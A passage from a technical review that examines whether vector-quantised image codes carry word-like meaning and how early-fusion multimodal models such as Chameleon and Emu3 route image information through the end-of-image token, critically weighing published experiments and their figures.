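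The difference agrees with the images, since the researchers report that the neutral prompt consistently produced white male doctors. The size of the difference is harder to interpret. With only the five highest-scoring codes per image instead of 20, the counts were 4.80 and 2.35, a ratio of about two instead of almost four. The codes for white doctors might also be common for reasons unrelated to skin colour, for example if some represent bright walls or coats. Counting how often each set appears in the other group's images would show how specific the sets are, but the study doesn't report this.

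Like the other tests, this one relies on a classifier that is separate from the image generator. The classifier receives the finished grid all at once and learns whatever distinguishes the groups. DALL-E mini produces its codes from a prompt and may rely on different regularities. CORTEX therefore shows that the codes contain information about a concept, and roughly where, but not how the generator selects them. To find that out, an analyst would have to change its codes or hidden states while it is producing an image and observe which codes follow.

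## Can a codebook be trained so that its codes carry word-like meaning?

Most of the codebooks examined so far were trained to reconstruct images. Researchers have tried to make codes more meaningful by training them to reproduce the features of a recognition network, by aligning them with captions, or by using a language model's word vectors as the codebook. The evidence is strongest for recognition features. Codes trained on them seem to follow object categories more closely, and language models answer questions about images better when given these codes. But this evidence concerns whole images or a few selected patches, so it doesn't show that single codes behave like words.

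### Why reconstruction favours colour and texture

Suppose a codebook has two codes for four patches, and only the average brightness of each patch matters:

| Patch | Brightness |
|---|---|
| Fur of a black cat | 0.20 |
| Wet asphalt | 0.25 |
| Fur of a white cat | 0.90 |
| Snow | 0.95 |

If one code covers the dark patches and the other the light ones, the best values for the two codes are 0.225 and 0.925, and the total squared error is 0.0025. If one code covers fur and the other covers ground, the best values are 0.55 and 0.60, and the error is 0.49, almost 200 times as large. Training on pixel error therefore groups the black cat with the asphalt.

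A person could still call the first code "dark". Real codes are harder to name, because a codebook vector in Chameleon has 256 numbers, and a code may stand for a mixture of shade, grain and edge direction that has no name. VQGAN's perceptual loss makes matching every pixel less important, but a black cat must still come out black, so using one code for both kinds of fur still leads to a high loss.

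This pressure remains even when the tokenizer has better features to round. Du, Guo and colleagues (2025) built the *VQRAE* tokenizer on pretrained vision encoders such as SigLIP 2, whose features already distinguish objects well. They first froze the encoder and trained the codebook and a decoder to reconstruct pixels. Then they trained all three together, with a penalty that kept the encoder's continuous features close to the original ones. The penalty applies to the features before they are rounded to codes, so no part of the loss directly requires the codes to preserve meaning.

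Du and colleagues then clustered ImageNet photographs by their continuous features and by their codes. The feature clusters grouped similar objects and animals, while the code clusters grouped similar textures. The features and codes came from the same tokenizer, which suggests that what the codes have to reconstruct matters more than what the encoder has learned. The evidence is a figure of example clusters without scores, but it fits poorly with the researchers' description of the codebook as "semantic".

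### Reproducing the features of a recognition network

VQ-KD changes what the codes have to reconstruct. The tokenizer learns to reproduce the features of a pretrained network, the teacher, instead of the pixels. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Image Understanding Makes for A Good Tokenizer for Image Generation*, compared it with VQGAN. If $t$ is the teacher's feature at one position and $\hat{t}$ is the feature rebuilt from the codes, the reconstruction loss is

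$$L_{\mathrm{rec}} = -\cos(\hat{t}, t)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. If the teacher gives black and white fur similar vectors and asphalt a very different one, a single code can now represent both kinds of fur with little error. After training the tokenizer, the researchers froze it and trained a separate decoder to turn its codes into pixels.

Wang and colleagues used four teachers: CLIP; a ViT trained on ImageNet's category labels; DINO, which learned from images without labels; and MAE, which learned to fill in hidden parts of images. To see what the codes represent, they randomly chose four ImageNet categories (golden retriever, pirate ship, valley and sea anemone) and plotted the features and codebook vectors with t-SNE, which maps points with many dimensions onto a plane, keeping neighbours together where possible. VQ-KD's features grouped by category,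 whereas VQGAN's did not, and several categories shared each VQGAN code. The researchers conclude that every VQ-KD code carries a clear meaning.

The plot doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Its four categories are different enough to be easy to separate, and it shows the version with the ViT teacher, which had already learned to sort photographs into those categories. Attention also lets such a teacher spread information across the image, so a patch of lawn beside a retriever might get a retriever-like feature. The patch's code could then indicate the category of the photograph rather than the content of the patch, which would make it a poor counterpart to a word.

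Wang and colleagues also trained a transformer to predict each tokenizer's codes. Lower perplexity means that the codes were easier to predict:

| Tokenizer | Codes in use, ImageNet | Perplexity, ImageNet | Codes in use, COCO | Perplexity, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQGAN | 4.9% | 116.75 | 2.4% | 47.89 |
| VQ-KD, CLIP teacher | 100% | 53.73 | 82.2% | 72.31 |
| VQ-KD, ViT teacher | 100% | 89.30 | 100% | 117.10 |
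| VQ-KD, DINO teacher | 100% | 74.07 | 100% | 129.93 |
| VQ-KD, MAE teacher | 100% | 280.06 | 100% | 317.98 |

With the CLIP teacher, perplexity on ImageNet was less than half of VQGAN's. On COCO, VQGAN had the lowest perplexity, which Wang and colleagues call misleading because it used so few codes. A rough correction divides the logarithm of the perplexity by its maximum for the $N$ codes in use:

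$$\frac{\log_2 \mathrm{PPL}}{\log_2 N}$$

VQ-KD's standard codebook has 8,192 entries. If VQGAN's was the same size, it used about 197 codes on COCO, and its ratio is 73%, compared with 49% for VQ-KD with CLIP. On ImageNet, the ratios are 79% for VQGAN and 44% for VQ-KD with CLIP. Even the MAE version of VQ-KD comes out more predictable than VQGAN on both datasets.

The ImageNet result may partly reflect the setup, because the transformer received each image's category and could easily predict any codes that merely repeated it. The COCO test is better evidence that the codes constrain one another, because the transformer received no category or caption. But codes can be predictable without carrying meaning. Ramanujan and colleagues made codes easier to predict by penalising unpredictable ones, without using a recognition network.

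### Do language models understand these codes better?

If codes carry information about objects, a language model should be able to use it. Du and colleagues used the LLaVA-1.5 recipe to train language models with visual input from several tokenizers. On SEED-Bench, a benchmark of general questions about images, the score was 38.2 with VQGAN's codes, 57.8 with VQ-KD's codes and 70.0 with continuous features from a pretrained encoder. VQ-KD closed about 62% of the gap between VQGAN and continuous features. On TextVQA, which tests reading text in images, the scores were 46.8, 48.2 and 61.7, so VQ-KD closed only 9% of the gap. The systems differ in more than their training target, but these results suggest that recognition features help codes represent objects much more than they help them represent letters.

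Xie, Du and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE-VL*, present a tokenizer that reconstructs both features and pixels. It adds SigLIP's features to those of its own image encoder, rounds the sum to a codebook of 32,768 entries, and passes the result to two decoders. One rebuilds the image, and the other rebuilds SigLIP's features $T$:

$$L = \underbrace{1 - \cos(\hat{T}, T)}_{\text{features}} + L_{\mathrm{img}} + L_{\mathrm{vq}}$$

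Here $L_{\mathrm{img}}$ and $L_{\mathrm{vq}}$ are the reconstruction and quantisation losses from VQGAN. Unlike in VQRAE, the feature loss applies after rounding, so the codes must preserve SigLIP's information. Adding the semantic parts raised a language model's average score on three sets of questions about images from 43.1 to 63.6.

Xie and colleagues also show which patches share a code in two photographs. In the first, one code appears on a cat's ears and another near its nose. In the second, a code appears on strawberries. They take this as evidence that a code can represent a concept. But the strawberries in one photograph also share a colour and a seeded texture, and a cat's two ears look alike, so a codebook for textures might produce the same result. Checking whether the strawberry code also appears on unripe strawberries, or on a black-and-white drawing of a strawberry, would be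 more informative.

The higher benchmark scores also do not show whether individual codes carry word-like meaning. A language model receives all of an image's codes and can combine them, as it combines fragments of words. Its answers may improve because the sequence contains more usable information about objects, even if no single code has a stable meaning.

### Aligning codes with captions

*LG-VQ* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds three text-based losses to an ordinary tokenizer such as VQGAN. A small transformer first processes the codes of an image. One loss moves the transformer's summary of the image closer to CLIP's vector for the caption and away from the vectors of other captions. Another trains a network to restore hidden words in the caption from the codes and the remaining words.

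The third loss concerns relationships between words. For each word in the caption, LG-VQ finds the position in the image whose processed vector is most similar to the word's vector, and looks up the original code there. For two words with vectors $w_i$ and $w_j$, matched to codes with vectors $e_i$ and $e_j$, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{rel}} = \sum_{(i,j)} \big(\cos(w_i, w_j) - \cos(e_i, e_j)\big)^2$$

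In one example, the words "wings" and "chest" have a similarity of 0.49 and their matched codes, 33 and 232, have a similarity of 0.46, so the squared difference is 0.0009. On the test images of CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, the average squared difference was 0.0351 for LG-VQ and 0.6374 for VQGAN. The typical mismatch, found by taking square roots, is therefore about 0.19 for LG-VQ and 0.80 for VQGAN, on a scale where similarity runs from −1 to 1.

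The difference is large, but the score appears to be the same quantity that LG-VQ's loss minimises. A low value on test images shows that the training generalised, and VQGAN was unlikely to do well because it never trained on the task. The score also measures how similar codes are to each other, not what any of them depicts. Swapping codes 33 and 232 would leave the loss for "wings" and "chest" unchanged, because the similarity of two vectors does not depend on their order.

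Only the matching step ties a code to a particular word. It uses vectors that have passed through a transformer, where attention can move information between positions, so the best match for "wings" may not be on the wings. The same word can also match different codes in different photographs. An analyst would want to know how often code 33 matches "wings" across the test images, and whether those matches fall on wings.

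The hidden-word test has a similar weakness. LG-VQ correctly restored a single hidden word 99.55% of the time in captions of celebrity faces and 83.65% of the time in captions of birds. The examples include "has" and "is", which a reader could often guess from the rest of the sentence. A network given the text without the codes would provide the necessary baseline.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a model could draw a box around the object that a phrase describes. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is more than half of the total area the two cover. Accuracy was 9.14% with VQGAN's codes and 9.62% with LG-VQ's. These results also depend on the model that draws the boxes, but an improvement of only about half a percentage point suggests that LG-VQ's codebook has not learned which code goes with which word. On questions about COCO images, accuracy rose from 37.82%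 with VQGAN's codes to 40.97% with LG-VQ's.

LG-VQ assumes that each word corresponds to one code. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails to capture more complex relationships, such as one code corresponding to several words. Polysemy is normal in text, so such a code could still carry word-like meaning, but the method has no way to represent this relationship.

### Using words as the codes

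A more literal approach fills the codebook with word vectors, so that every code has a word attached. *SweetTok* (Tan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) summarises several such methods. LQAE, from 2023, replaces the learned codebook with frozen word embeddings from BERT, a language model. SPAE, also from 2023, uses the vocabulary of a larger language model and arranges the codes in a pyramid to preserve information at several levels, from visual detail to meaning. The V2L Tokenizer, from 2024, starts from a CLIP encoder and adds a learned projection to align image and text vectors.

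The word attached to a patch may be an arbitrary label rather than a description. If training rewards only reconstruction, the encoder can learn to turn fur into "violin" as long as the decoder learns to turn "violin" back into fur. Frozen word vectors restrict this somewhat, because similar patches tend to map to neighbouring words, but a whole group of similar patches can still be assigned the wrong words. V2L starts from CLIP, which was trained to match images with text, so its words are more likely to describe the patches than words learned from reconstruction alone.

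Nearest-vector lookup also assigns a vocabulary entry to every patch, even when no word fits, such as for a patch of blurred background. Language models' vocabularies contain many word fragments, so the assigned entry may have little meaning on its own.

In one common test, a language model classifies a new image using a few examples. Each image is presented as a sequence of words, and each example comes with its category. Tan and colleagues adopt this procedure from SPAE. Success shows that similar images receive similar words, but the words need not describe the images correctly. If cats always produced "violin" and "Tuesday", the model could match a new cat to the earlier examples by the repeated words alone. To test whether the words' meanings matter, an experimenter could replace each word with a different one, using the same substitutions in the examples and the new image. If accuracy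 stayed the same, the words would be serving only as labels.

Liang and colleagues argue that methods of this kind have difficulty assigning correct words to images, and cite the captions that models produced from different codebooks for CUB-200. Their own figures are less clear:

| Caption score | VQGAN | V2L Tokenizer | LG-VQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 1.29 | 1.59 | 1.69 |
| ROUGE-L | 33.40 | 30.65 | 34.73 |
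| METEOR | 24.47 | 25.76 | 25.78 |
| CIDEr-D | 93.62 | 104.14 | 102.77 |

All four scores measure how closely a caption matches captions written by people, and higher is better. V2L beat VQGAN on three of them and had the highest CIDEr-D score overall. V2L's words may still be wrong for individual patches, since a captioning model can learn to translate wrong words into good captions. But the caption scores do not show that the words are wrong.

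SweetTok itself is a video tokenizer with a codebook of words from video captions. It uses nouns and adjectives for the appearance of the first frame, and verbs and adverbs for changes in later frames. Each word starts as a CLIP text vector, and a learned network $F$ moves it into the space of image features. For an appearance feature $z$, the tokenizer chooses the noun or adjective

$$k = \mathrm{argmin}_i\, \|z - F(c_i)\|$$

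where $c_i$ is the CLIP vector of word $i$. Because training adjusts $F$, the vector for "dog" could move to a place where it is useful for reconstructing something else, while the entry keeps its name.

Tan and colleagues present heatmaps of the regions that contributed most to particular words, and conclude that the words capture appearance and motion. The heatmaps use attention weights, which show where the encoder drew information from but not whether the word describes what is there. A more direct check would be to show people a region with its assigned word and a random word from the same codebook, and ask which fits better. If the words were only arbitrary labels, people would pick the assigned word about half the time.

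### LongCat-Next's visual words

Meituan's LongCat team takes the comparison with language further in *LongCat-Next* (2026), whose subtitle uses the term "lexicalizing" for modalities. The team calls the model's image tokens "visual words". The model processes text, images and audio as discrete tokens in one transformer. Its tokenizer starts from an encoder trained for meaning and alignment with language, then applies residual vector quantisation, which represents each position with several codes.

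The first codebook rounds the feature as usual, and each later codebook rounds what the previous ones left over. With $r_0 = z$, the steps at level $l$ are

$$k_l = \mathrm{argmin}_j\, \|r_{l-1} - e_j^{(l)}\|, \qquad r_l = r_{l-1} - e_{k_l}^{(l)}$$

In the earlier four-code example, the feature (0.6, 0.2) got code 1, which sits at (1, 0), leaving a remainder of (−0.4, 0.2). If a second codebook has an entry at (−0.4, 0.1), adding it gives (0.6, 0.1), which is much closer to the original feature. The same entry could correct a feature that got code 3. It therefore represents an adjustment, and its effect on the picture may depend on the code it adjusts.

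LongCat-Next adds the embeddings of the codes at each position, so the transformer receives their sum rather than the embedding of a single code. An analyst who treats each combination of codes as one word will have too few examples of most combinations, since three levels of 1,000 codes, for instance, would allow a billion of them. Counting each level separately gives more examples of each code, but the codes at later levels may have no meaning of their own.

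The tokenizer's design principle is "semantic completeness". For any question $Q$ about an image $I$, the codes $z$ should lead to nearly the same distribution of answers $A$ as the image itself:

$$P(A \mid z, Q) \approx P(A \mid I, Q)$$

This is a property of the whole sequence. A losslessly compressed image file meets the standard, because a computer can recover every pixel from it, but its individual bytes are not like words. The developers report that LongCat-Next outperforms specialised models such as Qwen3VL-A3B on visual understanding, which indicates that the code sequences hold much of the relevant information. Meeting the definition or scoring well on benchmarks does not show that a single code has the same meaning each time it appears. The developers write that the analogy with language is mainly conceptual.

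### What meaning costs in image detail

A code can hold only so much information, so the more it records about objects, the less it can record about appearance. If 8,192 codes were divided among 1,000 kinds of content, each kind would get about eight. Eight codes for a cat's ear cannot cover every combination of colour, lighting and angle. Xie and colleagues found that two other semantic tokenizers, SEED and LaVIT, preserved the basic subject of an image but changed its colours, background and number of objects.

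When Wang and colleagues skipped codebook training and used the cluster centres of a teacher's features as codes, the reconstructions lost detail. With CLIP as the teacher, reconstruction FID on ImageNet was 9.13, compared with 4.96 for VQ-KD. They attribute this to the clusters encoding little appearance detail. Carrying meaning cannot be the only cause of the loss, because the worst FID, 15.15, came from MAE, the teacher whose codes were least useful for generating images. A larger codebook recovers some detail. With CLIP as the teacher, VQ-KD's FID fell from 6.59 with 1,024 codes to 4.53 with 16,384.

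By this measure, VQ-KD reconstructs images no worse than VQGAN, whose reconstruction FID was 5.09. But VQGAN used only a twentieth of its codes, which made it a weak baseline. A decoder can also improve FID by adding plausible detail that isn't in the original image. In Du and colleagues' comparison, an autoencoder with a frozen recognition encoder had a much better FID than VQGAN (0.49 against 4.98) but a worse peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures pixel accuracy (19.23 decibels against 20.00).

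MUSE-VL reconstructs pixels somewhat less accurately than LlamaGen's tokenizer. It reached 20.14 decibels, compared with 20.79 for LlamaGen, or about 16% more squared error, even though its codebook is twice as large. Within MUSE-VL, however, adding the semantic parts improved FID from 2.63 to 2.26. The additional encoder may have contributed to this improvement, so the result does not show that meaning and detail never compete.

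Reconstruction and image understanding clearly competed in VQRAE. When Du and colleagues trained the encoder for reconstruction without the penalty that preserves its original features, pixel accuracy was 21.35 decibels, but the score on MME, a test of image understanding, was only 608.9. Two versions trained with the penalty scored above 1,430 on MME, but their pixel accuracy was 0.8 and 1.7 decibels lower. The MME scores come from the continuous features, so this trade-off concerns the encoder that produces both the features and the codes, not the meaning of the codes. VQRAE still has trouble reconstructing text, which Du and colleagues think is probably due in part to the same trade-off.

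### Testing both kinds of codebook in the same way

Wang et al.'s t-SNE plot comes closest to a direct comparison of meaning, because it shows the same categories under a reconstruction-trained codebook and a semantic one, but it gives no score. None of the three papers (Wang et al., Xie et al. and Du et al.) reports the purity or consistency of single codes for both kinds of codebook. That comparison is the one most needed to decide whether semantic training makes codes more like words.

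Such a test would compare two tokenizers trained with the same architecture, codebook size and images, differing only in what their codes must reconstruct. SPIN's outlines could provide a label for the image region each code covers. Shuffling these labels among regions would give the agreement between codes and labels expected by chance for each codebook.

A comparison of code purity would need to account for the number of codes in use, because rare codes look purer by chance. In Wang and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, VQ-KD used all its codes and VQGAN used about one in twenty. If the codebooks were the same size, a VQ-KD code would occur on average about a twentieth as often on the same images as a VQGAN code that was in use, and it could score higher for that reason alone.

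Whether a code stays consistent across images needs to be measured separately. A semantic codebook might give a cat's ear the same code when the light changes, while a codebook for colour and texture probably would not. But if the semantic codebook learns from a teacher model whose features depend heavily on the rest of the image, the ear's code might change when the cat moves from a sofa to a lawn.

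## What does an early-fusion model do with its image codes?

An early-fusion model processes image codes and text tokens in one transformer from the first layer on. Chameleon also lists them in one vocabulary. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024), the most detailed study of what happens inside such models, found that image and text states nonetheless stay separate at every layer in both Chameleon and Emu3. It also found that much of the information about an image's content reaches the text through a single position, the end-of-image token, which is a special token rather than an image code.

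### Six models and five tools

Serra and colleagues call Chameleon and Emu3 native multimodal models because Meta and BAAI trained them from scratch to generate both images and text. Neither model started from a language model or used an image encoder already trained to match images with text. The study covers the 7- and 34-billion-parameter versions of Chameleon. BAAI released separate versions of Emu3 for generating and understanding images, so the researchers fine-tuned the image-generating version on about 190,000 examples to do both. Their Emu3 results come from this fine-tuned model.

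The other four models, LLaVA-OneVision (LLaVA for short), Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U, all grew out of pretrained language models. LLaVA and Pixtral produce only text, while Janus and VILA-U also generate images. The researchers tested the models on captions for photographs (Flickr30k and COCO), questions about photographs (VQAv2) and ImageNet pictures of animals. They relied mainly on five tools:

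- Cosine similarity compares the directions of an image state and a text state, and is 0 if they are at right angles.
- Clustering groups nearby states without using their labels. A homogeneity score of 1 means that every cluster contains only image states or only text states.
- Neighbourhood overlap measures how often images of the same kind have similar states at a given position.
- Attention knockout sets chosen attention weights to zero, so that text positions can no longer read from certain image positions.
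- Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another, to see whether the output changes to match.

### Image and text states stay apart

The researchers took 10,000 image–caption pairs from Flickr30k and compared image and text states at each layer. In both sizes of Chameleon, the median cosine similarity between the two was below 0.10 throughout. In Emu3 it started at 0.2 and fell to 0 in the last layers, while in LLaVA it started at about 0.2 and rose to 0.5. They also clustered the states. Homogeneity was always 1 in Chameleon and Emu3, meaning no cluster mixed image and text states, whereas in LLaVA it dropped from almost 1 to about 0.6. Janus, Pixtral and VILA-U resembled LLaVA.

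Lin and colleagues list a shared representation space for images and text among the advantages of Chameleon's design, but these measurements show little sign of one. *Mixture-of-Transformers* (2024) provides independent evidence against a shared space, from a 7-billion-parameter Chameleon-style model that also handles speech. In a plot of the model's hidden states along the directions in which they vary most, images, text and speech consistently occupied different regions.

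A shared vocabulary therefore doesn't guarantee shared representations. *Mind the Gap No More* (2026) argues theoretically that a unified vocabulary removes the initial gap between modalities, and supports this with a model of DNA and text. But DNA sequences are already strings of symbols, and the paper leaves open whether the result extends to vector-quantised images. Chameleon has a unified vocabulary, yet its image and text states are nearly orthogonal, which suggests that the result does not extend to such images.

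A cosine near 0 can still hide some shared content. Suppose every image state contains a vector of length 10 that marks it as an image, and every text state contains a different vector of length 10 that marks it as text. Each state also contains a vector of length 2 for its content, which is the same for a photograph of a dog and a sentence about that dog. If all the other vectors are at right angles, the cosine between the photograph and the sentence is

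$$\frac{2^2}{10^2 + 2^2} \approx 0.04$$

The cosine between the photograph and a sentence about a ship is 0. Both values would count as "nearly orthogonal", although the model represents the dog identically in both forms.

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) found evidence of such shared content in Chameleon-7B. Across 1,000 COCO images, the model's states for an image and its caption were more similar than the average for mismatched pairs. At an image's code positions, the logit lens also gave more probability to nouns from the image's own caption than to nouns from an unrelated one. The match was weaker for single patches. The name of the object that filled a patch scored above a random object's name at only one middle layer, and the difference was not statistically significant. The content shared by Chameleon's image and text states therefore seems to concern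 the whole image more than each code's own region.

The shared part also appears to be small. In *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers*, Ogata and Nakashima (2026) compared the main directions in which a model's states vary across images with the main directions in which they vary across written descriptions of those images. They scored the overlap from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). In Chameleon, it peaked at 0.091 at layer 4 and fell to 0.047 by layer 11. Random sets of directions overlapped by 0.061 in their calibration for Gemma 4 12B, and the figure for Chameleon should be similar. In Gemma 4 12B, which receives continuous patches, the overlap between images and text reached 0.53.

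*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that intervening on the direction that separates text from images changes Chameleon's accuracy on reasoning tasks, so the separation is not just an unused by-product of training.

### Where information about the image gathers

If image and text states stay separate, attention has to carry information from one to the other. Serra and colleagues gave the models pictures of animals followed by the words "This animal is a" and measured how much the text tokens attended to each position in the image part of the prompt, including the end-of-image token.

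In Chameleon-7B, the end-of-image token received 40–50% of this attention between layers 2 and 6, and at least 15–20% in the second half of the network. The last image code received more, between 66% and 86% in the middle and final layers. The 32nd image code also stood out between layers 5 and 10. Because Chameleon's codes run row by row through a 32×32 grid, the 32nd and last codes appear to cover the top right and bottom right corners of the picture, where the animal is unlikely to be. In Emu3, the end-of-image token received more than 30–40% of the attention after layer 10, and a few tokens for the image's size received 10–40% in the early and final layers.

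High attention doesn't show that a position holds useful information, so the researchers also measured neighbourhood overlap. For each of 10,000 images, 100 from each of 100 kinds of animal, they took the model's state at a given position and found the 30 images with the most similar states. If $N_k(i)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of image $i$, and $C(i)$ is the set of images showing the same kind of animal, the overlap is

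$$\chi = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |N_k(i) \cap C(i)|$$

With $n = 10{,}000$ and $k = 30$, random neighbours would give an overlap of about 0.01. At the end-of-image token, the overlap rose above 0.4 in Chameleon-7B (about 12 of the 30 nearest images showed the same kind of animal) and above 0.25 in Emu3 (about 8 of 30). It stayed high through the remaining layers. The overlap was close to zero at the 32nd token, the last code and the size tokens, even though they received a lot of attention. The other image positions held some information about the animal in the early layers but gradually lost it after about layer 10.

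The pattern was reversed in LLaVA, where the overlap stayed above 0.4 at the image positions but started around 0.2 at the end-of-image token and fell below 0.1. Comparing the states with captions of COCO images instead of animal names gave similar results.

Processing order may help explain why the end-of-image token is useful in these models. Each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so a code in the top row has no information about the rows below. The last code has access to the whole image, but in training its state only has to predict that the image is over. The end-of-image token comes after all the codes, and its state has to predict the text that follows. This can't be the full explanation, because VILA-U also learned to predict both image and text tokens but doesn't gather its information at that token.

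### When Chameleon stops needing the codes

Ogata and Nakashima's experiments independently support the timing in Chameleon. They averaged the hidden states at all image positions and trained a linear classifier at each layer to recognise 31 concepts. In Chameleon, accuracy was low at the input, peaked at layer 8 and then declined.

Before the first layer, the average state is just the mean of the embedding rows for the image's codes, so the classifier can use only how often each code occurs. Its low starting accuracy suggests that these counts reveal little about the image's subject, unlike counts of words such as "flour" and "oven", which suggest a recipe. Two models that receive lightly processed patches also started low, at 8.4% for Gemma 4 12B and 9.7% for Fuyu, where guessing would give 3.2%. Qwen3-VL, whose vision encoder has already processed the image, started at 94.2%.

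The researchers also compared each model's layers with those of DINOv2, a pretrained vision network. Chameleon's first layers arranged the images most like DINOv2's early layers, and its later layers resembled DINOv2's later ones. Ogata and Nakashima call this stage a "virtual encoder" because the transformer does work that other models leave to a separate vision encoder. Chameleon's codes are therefore closer to raw visual input than to words when they enter the transformer.

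In a causal test, the researchers added strong noise to all of Chameleon's image positions at one layer at a time and asked the model whether the picture showed something alive. Without noise, the model answered correctly 87.1% of the time. Always giving the more common answer would be correct 64.5% of the time.

| Layer with noise | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 64.5% |
| 8 | 68.5% |
| 9 | 75.0% |
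| 10 | 80.6% |
| 11 | 91.1% |

By layer 11, the model no longer needed the states at the code positions for this question. The score above 87.1% is probably due to chance, because the difference is five answers on only 124 images. The test didn't include the end-of-image token separately, so it supports Serra and colleagues' claim about when the information leaves the codes but not their claim about where it goes.

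### Blocking the end-of-image token

Serra and colleagues used knockout to locate the route. They ran each model twice on 2,000 examples per dataset, once blocking text from reading the end-of-image token and once blocking it from reading all other image positions. The table gives caption scores (CIDEr) for COCO photographs and accuracy on VQAv2 questions.

| Model | Task | Nothing blocked | End-of-image token blocked | Other image positions blocked |
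|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | Captions | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Chameleon-7B | Questions | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Emu3 | Captions | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Emu3 | Questions | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| LLaVA | Captions | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| LLaVA | Questions | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| VILA-U | Captions | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| VILA-U | Questions | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.39 |

Blocking one token left Chameleon almost unable to caption images, and hurt its captions more than blocking all 1,024 image codes did. With that token blocked, the larger Chameleon's caption score fell from 0.47 to 0.01. In LLaVA and VILA-U, blocking the same token made almost no difference, but blocking the other image positions made captioning impossible.

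The results for Emu3 are less clear. Serra and colleagues report that performance fell by roughly 50% across tasks, but their figures show drops of 48% for COCO captions, 55% for Flickr30k captions, 31% for recognising animals and only 16% for questions. On questions, blocking the image positions did more harm than blocking the end-of-image token. Emu3 may still read small details directly from the image positions, which would matter more for questions than for captions, since a caption needs only the gist of a picture.

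Chameleon-7B has a similar exception. Blocking only its last image code lowered the COCO caption score from 0.48 to 0.32, about three quarters of the drop from blocking all the codes, yet that position had almost no neighbourhood overlap with animal names or captions. The position may contain information that those measures miss, or the model may malfunction when it loses a position that normally receives most of the attention. Ogata and Nakashima's noise test favours the second explanation, at least for simple questions, because noise at all the code positions did no harm from layer 11 on. In the larger Chameleon, blocking the last code had little effect.

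LLaVA's score of 0.00 suggests that the intervention stopped it from giving valid answers at all, since a model that cannot see the image can still guess "yes" or "no". VILA-U, for example, answered 39% of the questions correctly with its image positions blocked.

### Replacing one image's summary with another's

The patching experiment tested whether changing the state of the end-of-image token alone is enough to change the model's description of an image. It used ten pairs of animals, such as bald eagle and barn spider, with 100 images of each animal. While the model processed an eagle image, the researchers replaced that token's state at one layer with its state from a spider image and left the eagle's image codes unchanged.

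They compared the model's probabilities $q$ for the next word with the probabilities $p$ it gives for an actual spider image:

$$\mathrm{Similarity}(q, p) = \sum_i \min(q_i, p_i)$$

If the model gives "spider" a probability of 0.8 and "eagle" 0.2 for the spider image, and gives each 0.5 after patching, the similarity is $0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7$. Identical distributions have a similarity of 1.

The similarity rose sharply about 30% of the way through the network and peaked at 0.86 in Chameleon and 0.70 in Emu3. Patching the token made the second animal more probable than the first in about 90% of cases in Chameleon and 75% in Emu3, but had no measurable effect in LLaVA. The paired animals look very different, so the experiment shows that the token carries the broad category of an image, but not whether it carries enough detail to distinguish two similar birds.

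Wu and colleagues show that the code positions can also affect what Chameleon writes. They gave Chameleon-7B images with two plain colours and asked it to name both. They replaced the hidden states at one colour's positions, from a chosen layer onwards, with a vector made by subtracting the old colour word's unembedding row from the new colour word's. With the best starting layer, the model named both the new colour and the unchanged one in over 80% of 48 cases.

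This result is compatible with a narrow gate, because the inserted information could still have reached the answer through the end-of-image token. But it is evidence against the idea that text and image states are too different to interact. Chameleon can use text vectors at image positions, although its own image states point in other directions. The evidence covers only red, green, blue and black, because the model could not reliably recognise other colours even without an intervention.

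### Consequences for reading a model token by token

The end-of-image token has the same vocabulary entry and embedding for every image. A search for it would return every image in the collection, and its nearest neighbours in the embedding table would reveal nothing about any particular picture. Its position is the most informative one for image understanding in Chameleon, but an analyst can learn about the image there only from the hidden state.

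Text models also gather meaning at later positions. Kaplan and colleagues found the meaning of "cats" at its last piece, "ts". But "ca" and "ts" spell the word, so an analyst can still see which tokens contributed. In Chameleon, 1,024 codes may contribute to one state, and an analyst can't tell what the code in the corner of the picture added by looking at the code or at how much attention it receives.

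The codes matter to the computation, since noise at their positions in the first eight layers reduced Chameleon's performance to chance. This meets only part of the fifth test of word-like identity, which also requires a code's effect to match its apparent content. The experiments did not test that requirement, because they blocked or corrupted whole positions without exchanging one code for another. To complete the test, an analyst could replace a code that usually appears on fur with one that usually appears on feathers, and check whether the state at the end-of-image token moves towards birds.

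### Why do Chameleon and Emu3 have a narrow gate?

Quantisation alone does not explain the pattern. VILA-U also quantises its image features, using several codes per position, but its image and text states mix in the later layers and its image positions keep the information about the picture. It quantises features from an encoder already trained to match images with text.

Serra and colleagues suggest that three factors work together: learning to generate images as well as text, training from scratch, and a low-level tokenizer such as VQGAN. The six models vary in these respects as follows:

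| Model | Trained from scratch | Generates images | Input for understanding images | Narrow gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | Yes | Yes | VQGAN codes | Yes |
| Emu3 | Yes | Yes | VQGAN codes | Yes, but weaker |
| VILA-U | No | Yes | Quantised, text-aligned features | No |
| Janus | No | Yes | Continuous, text-aligned features | No |
| LLaVA | No | No | Continuous, text-aligned features | No |
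| Pixtral | No | No | Continuous features | No |

Learning to generate images isn't enough to produce a narrow gate, because VILA-U and Janus both learn to generate images and neither has one. VILA-U is the better evidence, since Janus uses separate pathways for understanding and generating images. Generation could still be necessary in combination with something else. Training from scratch and a low-level tokenizer always occur together in these models, so we can't tell from the comparison which of them matters.

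Gemma 4 12B provides some evidence that low-level input alone is not the cause. Its patches are closer to raw pixels than VQGAN codes are, yet its image states come to overlap strongly with its text states, and it depends on its image positions until about layer 22. However, it differs from Chameleon in much more than its input, and Ogata and Nakashima did not test its end-of-image token.

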